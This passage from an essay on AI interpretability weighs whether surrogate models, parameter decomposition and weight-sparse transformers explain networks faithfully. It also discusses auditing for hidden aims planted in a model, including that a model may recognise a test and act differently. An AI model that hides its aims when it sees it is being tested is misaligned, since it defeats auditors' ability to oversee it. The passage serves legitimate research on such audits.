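Méloux and colleagues describe a pragmatic position along these lines, on which an explanation needs only to predict the network's behavior or help people control it. This position played a part in a dispute about distributed alignment search. Critics argued that a swap can work through a *dormant pathway*, which has no effect unless the intervention activates it, in which case the explanation would misrepresent the mechanism. Defenders replied, among other things, that the method still allowed them to predict and manipulate the network. Méloux and colleagues think that such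 disputes end once both sides state what they want the explanation for. They also point out that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics posit different things but make the same predictions.

For a language model, the claim that an explanation's predictions hold on all inputs is only a guess unless someone proves it, because there are too many inputs to test. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts of 20 tokens.

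People also change networks after explaining them. Suppose Texas moved its capital to Houston and engineers wanted to update a language model. If the model links each city to Texas and then Texas to its capital, changing the second link should correct its answers for every Texan city. If it links each city directly to the capital, the engineers have to change all of those links. Agreement on all inputs is therefore enough for predicting an unchanged network but not for repairing one, because two explanations that predict the same answer to every prompt before the update can predict different results after it.

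| Test | Failure it can reveal | Failure it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on held-out inputs | Missing behaviour that is common | Rare behaviour, wrong variables, skipped steps |
| Agreement on unusual inputs | Reliance on a variable the network ignores | A different mechanism for the same function |
| Comparison with random explanations | A measure that rewards meaningless explanations | An explanation that beats chance but is wrong |
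| Changing a feature in the network | A supposed step that has no effect | Steps without a feature, features that merge several units |
| Interchange intervention | An algorithm whose steps respond differently from the network's | Rival algorithms that also pass, maps that do the work themselves |
| Planted mechanism | A method that can't recover a known mechanism | Problems that arise only in ordinary networks |

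## Is a second model worth using if its account may be false?

None of these tests can prove that a second model's explanation is true of the original network, so anyone who relies on the explanation risks being misled. Cynthia Rudin thinks this risk is too great for decisions about bail or medical treatment, and would instead use models that people can understand directly. Defenders of second models reply that a partly false explanation can still help people understand the network, or that it can suggest ideas to check with other methods.

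### Rudin's dilemma

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that an explanation of a black box (a model that is secret or too complicated to follow) is either unnecessary or wrong. An explanation that matched everything the model computes would equal the model, and people could use it in the model's place. Any other explanation is wrong for some inputs. One that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and Rudin thinks that people who can't tell when it is wrong should trust neither the explanation nor the model.

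The first half of this argument depends on whether the second model must match only the network's answers or also how the network reaches them. If a short list of rules gave the same answer as a network for every possible patient, a hospital could switch off the network and use the rules, as Rudin says. But the rules might still be a false account of how the network had diagnosed last year's patients. Matching every answer also doesn't help if nobody can read the second model, as with the million-leaf tree for parity.

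If a second model disagrees with the original network 10% of the time, a doctor can discard its explanations in those cases. Rudin considers it a bigger problem that a second model with almost identical answers may use completely different features. She suggests calling such models "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations. They would still have a modest use, since a summary can correctly describe a trend in a network's answers without describing the cause.

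### Does a readable model cost accuracy?

Rudin's alternative is practical only if readable models are accurate enough. She calls the trade-off between accuracy and readability a myth, though mainly for structured data with meaningful features, such as a person's age and number of past offences. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, she found that algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance on a fixed dataset. Readable models helped the team find errors in the data, and correcting these errors improved the predictions significantly.

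Her main example from criminal justice is CORELS, an algorithm that searches for the list of rules *f* that minimises

$$\text{share of cases misclassified by } f+\lambda\times\text{number of rules in } f$$

With λ = 0.01, an extra rule has to reduce the error by at least one percentage point. For defendants in Broward County, CORELS found a list of three rules. The list predicts a new arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. Rudin reports that the list is as accurate as COMPAS, and that more complex machine-learning methods do about equally well.

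Results for predicting reoffending may not hold for other structured data. In Eshbaugh's insurance example, the network predicted costs better than an ordinary linear formula did. A more flexible readable model might have predicted as well as the network, but Rudin accepts that building one can take considerable computation and expertise.

Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box if a readable model performs equally well. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes a version in which the deployer must prove that no such model exists, with the expected result that black boxes would rarely, if ever, be used for these decisions. This would be very hard to prove, because although CORELS can show that no better list of rules exists for a given dataset, nobody can search every kind of readable model. Her weaker proposal, that organisations report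 how accurate readable methods are on the same task, requires no such proof.

The claim about accuracy doesn't hold for language models. Their input is text, which has no small set of meaningful columns to build rules from. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes language models trained to be more readable and estimates that they need 100 to 1,000 times more computation than ordinary models of similar ability. Rudin's rule would not prohibit using a language model to write code or answer open questions, because no readable model does these tasks equally well. It could still apply if a hospital used a language model to predict a risk from a few entries in a patient's record.

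### When is a distortion harmless?

Physicists often treat gas molecules as points that take up no space, which is false but makes little difference to the calculated pressure when the gas is thin. In *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (2022), the philosopher Will Fleisher argues that second models can work the same way. Scientific models misrepresent their subjects and still give genuine understanding, so the fact that a second model functions differently from the network is not a decisive objection to it. In 2019, Andrés Páez argued that explanations of AI should aim to help particular users understand it, and that this aim allows a looser standard than strict truth.

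Emily Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022) that the main limit on using neural networks to understand the world is a lack of evidence linking the model to what it represents, rather than the model's complexity. By the same standard, a simple second model gives little understanding of a network without evidence linking the two.

A distortion is harmless for a particular question if correcting it would not change the answer enough to matter. People also need to know when a distortion is harmless. Physicists know when they can ignore the size of molecules because they have more accurate equations that include it.

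Suppose a network scores loan applicants by income *i* and debt *d*, both measured in standard deviations from the average, and approves anyone with a score above zero:

$$f(i,d)=2i-d+0.1\,i\,d$$

A surrogate leaves out the last term and uses 2*i* − *d*. Whether this distortion matters depends on the question. If an applicant asks whether paying off debt would help, the distortion hardly matters, because each unit of debt lowers the score by 1 in the surrogate and by between 0.8 and 1.2 in the network for anyone whose income is within two standard deviations of the average. But if an applicant with *i* = 0.95 and *d* = 2 asks about the decision itself, the surrogate gives a score of −0.10 and a refusal, while the network gives 0.09 and an approval.

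A surrogate that used the neighbourhood's average income instead of the applicant's own could correctly describe which neighbourhoods get loans. But it would be useless as advice, because moving to a richer area wouldn't change the network's score.

Researchers can check the claim about debt by changing many applicants' debt and querying the network. Claims about a language model's interior are harder to defend as idealisations, because nobody has a more accurate description that would show what a transcoder left out and when the omission matters. Fleisher's argument shows that a false explanation can be worth having, but researchers still need evidence that each explanation's distortions are harmless for the question they are asking.

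### Hypotheses for other methods to check

Many researchers claim only that a second model is useful for suggesting hypotheses they can test by intervention, such as the Texas step between Dallas and "Austin". A false suggestion then wastes only the time spent testing it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using their autoencoder's descriptions in this way.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* compares this advice to the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's distinction between discovery and justification. A hypothesis can come from anywhere, but it needs separate evidence. Šekrst and Geld object that such evidence is hardest to get for the behaviour the tool is meant to catch. Researchers can check whether a model plans a rhyme, but they can't observe whether it believes that someone is testing it. They know the right answer when they have planted a hidden aim in a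 model, but they don't have that answer for a model in ordinary use.

The objection is strong, but hidden aims can be tested to some extent. A harmful aim must affect behaviour at some point, so an auditor can try to create a situation in which the suspected aim would affect what the model does. The agents did this when they asked for a recipe and got one with chocolate. If the model acts as predicted, that supports the hypothesis, although other aims could lead to the same action. If it doesn't, the auditor has learned little, because the model may have recognised the test. Second models are therefore more useful for finding a hidden aim than for showing that a model has none. Barez and colleagues consider it unclear whether current methods for studying a network's interior are suitable and sufficient for failures that behavioural tests miss.

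Šekrst and Geld propose three requirements for descriptions from such autoencoders. Researchers should separate the words that identify an activation from claims about what it does. They should test a sample of those claims by intervention and label any that haven't passed as hypotheses. They should also check more when a mistake would be more serious, so an auditor would need more evidence than someone looking for ideas. Šekrst and Geld also suggest publishing the error rate for claims that people can check against the text, and treating it as a minimum error rate for claims about the model's processing. That seems a sensible warning, but the error rate for claims about processing could be lower.

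### Splitting the original weights

Another response is to explain the network through its own parts. Arora, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, trace circuits through MLP neurons, which they find to be as sparse a set of units as the features of sparse autoencoders. *Parameter decomposition* instead splits the network's weight matrices into simpler pieces that add up to the original:

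$$W=\sum_c u_c v_c^{\top}+\Delta$$

Each piece measures how far the input points in the direction *v* and adds that amount of *u* to the output. The remainder Δ makes the sum exact, and training keeps it small. The aim is to find simple pieces, only a few of which are necessary for any one input.

The earliest version, attribution-based parameter decomposition (2025), used pieces as large as the whole network, which took too much memory. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) introduced the smaller pieces in the formula. An auxiliary network estimates each piece's importance *g*, from 0 to 1, for the current input. Training then multiplies each piece by a random number *m* between *g* and 1, so a piece with an importance of 1 stays fully on and one with an importance of 0 can be anywhere from off to fully on. Any resulting change in the network's output is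 penalised.

Switching off all the unimportant pieces at once would be easier, but it would let false decompositions pass. Suppose a network multiplies its input by 3, and the training data contain only the inputs 1 and 2. A decomposition could have one piece for each input, both with a weight of 3, and a third piece with a weight of −3 that it marks as never important. The weights add up to 3, which matches the network. With only the first piece switched on, the input 1 gives the correct output, 3. Switching on the second piece as well gives 6, which reveals the mistake. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) describes the general case, a lookup table with one piece for every training example. It reproduces every output in the training data without reflecting anything inside the network.

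Random settings may miss the combinations that do the most damage, so Bushnaq and colleagues added an adversary that searches for them. They also added a penalty on pieces that the network often needs, which makes training more likely to separate unrelated functions. They applied the method to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. The method used about 10,000 pieces, of which an average of 205 were important for any one token. The table shows how well the network predicted text with different pieces switched on. The last column shows what fraction of its training the original network had completed when it reached the same loss.

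| Pieces in use | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant pieces set at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with some importance | 2.94 | 12% |

The important pieces alone therefore predict text about as well as the network did early in its training. The adversary did more damage, which shows that some of the supposedly unimportant pieces matter by the method's own standard. It found settings of those pieces that raised the KL divergence from the original network to 0.83 after 20 steps of searching and to 25 after 160 steps.

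Bushnaq and colleagues don't want complete resistance to the adversary, because the adversary can combine small amounts of noise from many unused pieces into a large error. They argue that leaving those pieces out gives a description that is "mostly mechanistically faithful" and much shorter. They state that what this idealisation leaves out should matter only for very rare combinations of changes. But they don't know how much resistance is enough, so whether their decomposition meets that condition remains open.

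### Is a decomposition free of the second model's biases?

Bushnaq and colleagues describe their pieces as a different set of coordinates for the same weights. Any combination of the pieces still has the original network's design, whereas a transcoder can compute things that the original layer couldn't. The pieces also cover attention layers, which transcoders leave out.

Training still influences which pieces researchers find, because an auxiliary network estimates their importance and the penalties define what counts as simple. Bushnaq and colleagues have no reason to think their penalties are the best choice. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) reports that when Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition from different random starts, the best-matching pieces had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.5. Splitting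 the original weights rules out some false explanations, but many different splits of the same weights are possible.

At the same sparsity, the decomposition damaged predictions less than transcoders trained in the usual way. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained both for the same objectives, the decomposition no longer had a clear lead, although the transcoders did worse on tests that differed from their training.

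Because the pieces belong to the network, people can edit them directly. Bushnaq and colleagues changed the output vector of one piece that the network used for emoticons, and the network then tended to complete emoticons with the letter "o". Ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples made the same change with fewer side effects. Bushnaq and colleagues had also chosen an easy case that involved few pieces.

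Vigouroux and Sharkey report a more demanding edit. They reduced the computation needed for decomposition by splitting only the parts of the weights that a network uses for chosen inputs and leaving the rest in the remainder. For CSS, the code that sets the style of web pages, this took about 7% of the computation of the full decomposition. They then studied a network with 12 layers and 85 million parameters, not counting those for individual tokens. In Python code, it completed "import numpy as" with "np" and "import pandas as" with "pd". When Vigouroux and Sharkey exchanged the output vectors in two pairs of pieces, the completions swapped too, with almost no effect on most other text. The pieces had not been trained to work after such an exchange, so this is good evidence that they contain the two associations. They may not contain all of the relevant mechanism, though, since a decomposition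 may miss a part that duplicates another.

### Larger models

In their linkpost for *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq and colleagues called parameter decomposition "more-or-less ready" to use on models that people care about. Vigouroux and Sharkey estimate that the method would have to scale up by several orders of magnitude to work on the most capable language models.

In *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026), Cao, Pruinelli and Thai decomposed only one weight matrix in each of three models: GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3-8B, which has about 8 billion parameters. To test whether the pieces were readable, they showed a language model four examples that used a given piece and one that didn't, and asked it to find the odd one out. For Gemma, it succeeded 62% of the time with their pieces and 20% of the time, the same as guessing, with pieces from Bushnaq and colleagues' method.

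This result counts against the claim that the earlier method is ready for larger models. However, Cao and colleagues got their better scores by changing what the pieces have to do. Their pieces must reproduce the output of the chosen matrix, and features of the network's activations determine which pieces are active. The pieces no longer have to add up to the original weights or work when others are switched on and off in any combination. Cao and colleagues tried such requirements and found mixed or negative effects. They also show that a transcoder is a special case of their method. Their pieces are therefore close to being a second model again. The odd-one-out test measures how readable the pieces are, not whether the network uses them.

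### Networks with few connections

Gao and colleagues apply Rudin's advice to language models by making the original network easier to read. After each training step, they keep only the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. In their sparsest networks, about one weight in a thousand is non-zero. With so few connections, a network is less able to spread one concept over many units.

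The researchers trained the networks on Python code and chose 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they fixed as many units as possible at their average values while keeping the error low. The circuits that remained were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary networks with the same overall loss. The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and nine connections. One neuron detects an opening mark, and another distinguishes single from double. An attention head then finds the mark and copies its type to the end of the string.

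Another circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It measures how deeply the list is nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. Two open brackets give an average of 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.02 over 100. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the network would close a long nested list with one bracket instead of two, and it did. Ordinary networks of similar ability made the same mistake. Predicting an unexpected failure is a harder test of an explanation than matching familiar outputs.

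*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial share of the remaining weights can be explained one at a time, which is not true of ordinary networks. But even the simplest circuits each took about a day of a researcher's work, and Gao and colleagues have struggled to keep the networks readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They think such networks are unlikely ever to match the most capable models.

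A readable network doesn't guarantee a true explanation either, because cutting out a circuit creates a new, smaller model. In *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated much of the work on simple stories, then looked for circuits that could do a nonsense task, predicting "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. One circuit with about 30 nodes was right more than 95% of the time, although the network had no reason to have learned the task. The real task of choosing "he" or "she" took about 10 nodes. Some nodes also had a different role in the circuit than in the full network.

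In another test, the network had to complete sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" with the pronoun that matches the first name, in this case "him". In the examples Drori used to find circuits, one name was always a man's and the other a woman's, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name. When both people had the same gender, the full network still gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81%. Many of the circuits gave it a probability near zero, so they must have used the wrong rule.

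Drori blames how he removed units, not the training of sparse networks. He set removed units to zero, and suspects that replacing them with averages, as Gao and colleagues did, might have given more faithful circuits. A commenter who works on parameter decomposition suggested removing random or adversarially chosen sets of units instead, so that a circuit can't depend on removing exactly the right combination.

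### Bridges to an ordinary network

To explain an existing network, Gao and colleagues train a sparse network alongside it and connect the two with *bridges*. Before every attention layer and every MLP, an encoder converts the existing network's activations into the sparse network's, and a decoder converts them back. Training requires that a computation can switch from one network to the other partway through and still produce the existing network's output.

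They tested this on an ordinary network with four layers. In the sparse network, they changed the unit for double quotation marks to the value it would have for single ones, then used the bridge to make the corresponding change in the ordinary network. The ordinary network's probability of writing a single mark rose steeply. A similar change to a unit that detects lines ending in a colon had a weaker effect.

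The sparse network and its bridges are also a second model, and Gao and colleagues note that each bridge can be viewed as a sparse autoencoder. Because the two networks have to match at many points, they can't follow completely different steps. But within a single layer, the sparse network could use a method with fewer connections than the ordinary network's, as Olah's transcoder did when it memorised a list.

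Gao and colleagues suggest saving computation by training a bridged network only on a narrow set of important tasks, such as those involving deception. The network's explanations would then need independent checks in the cases where Šekrst and Geld expect such checks to be scarcest.
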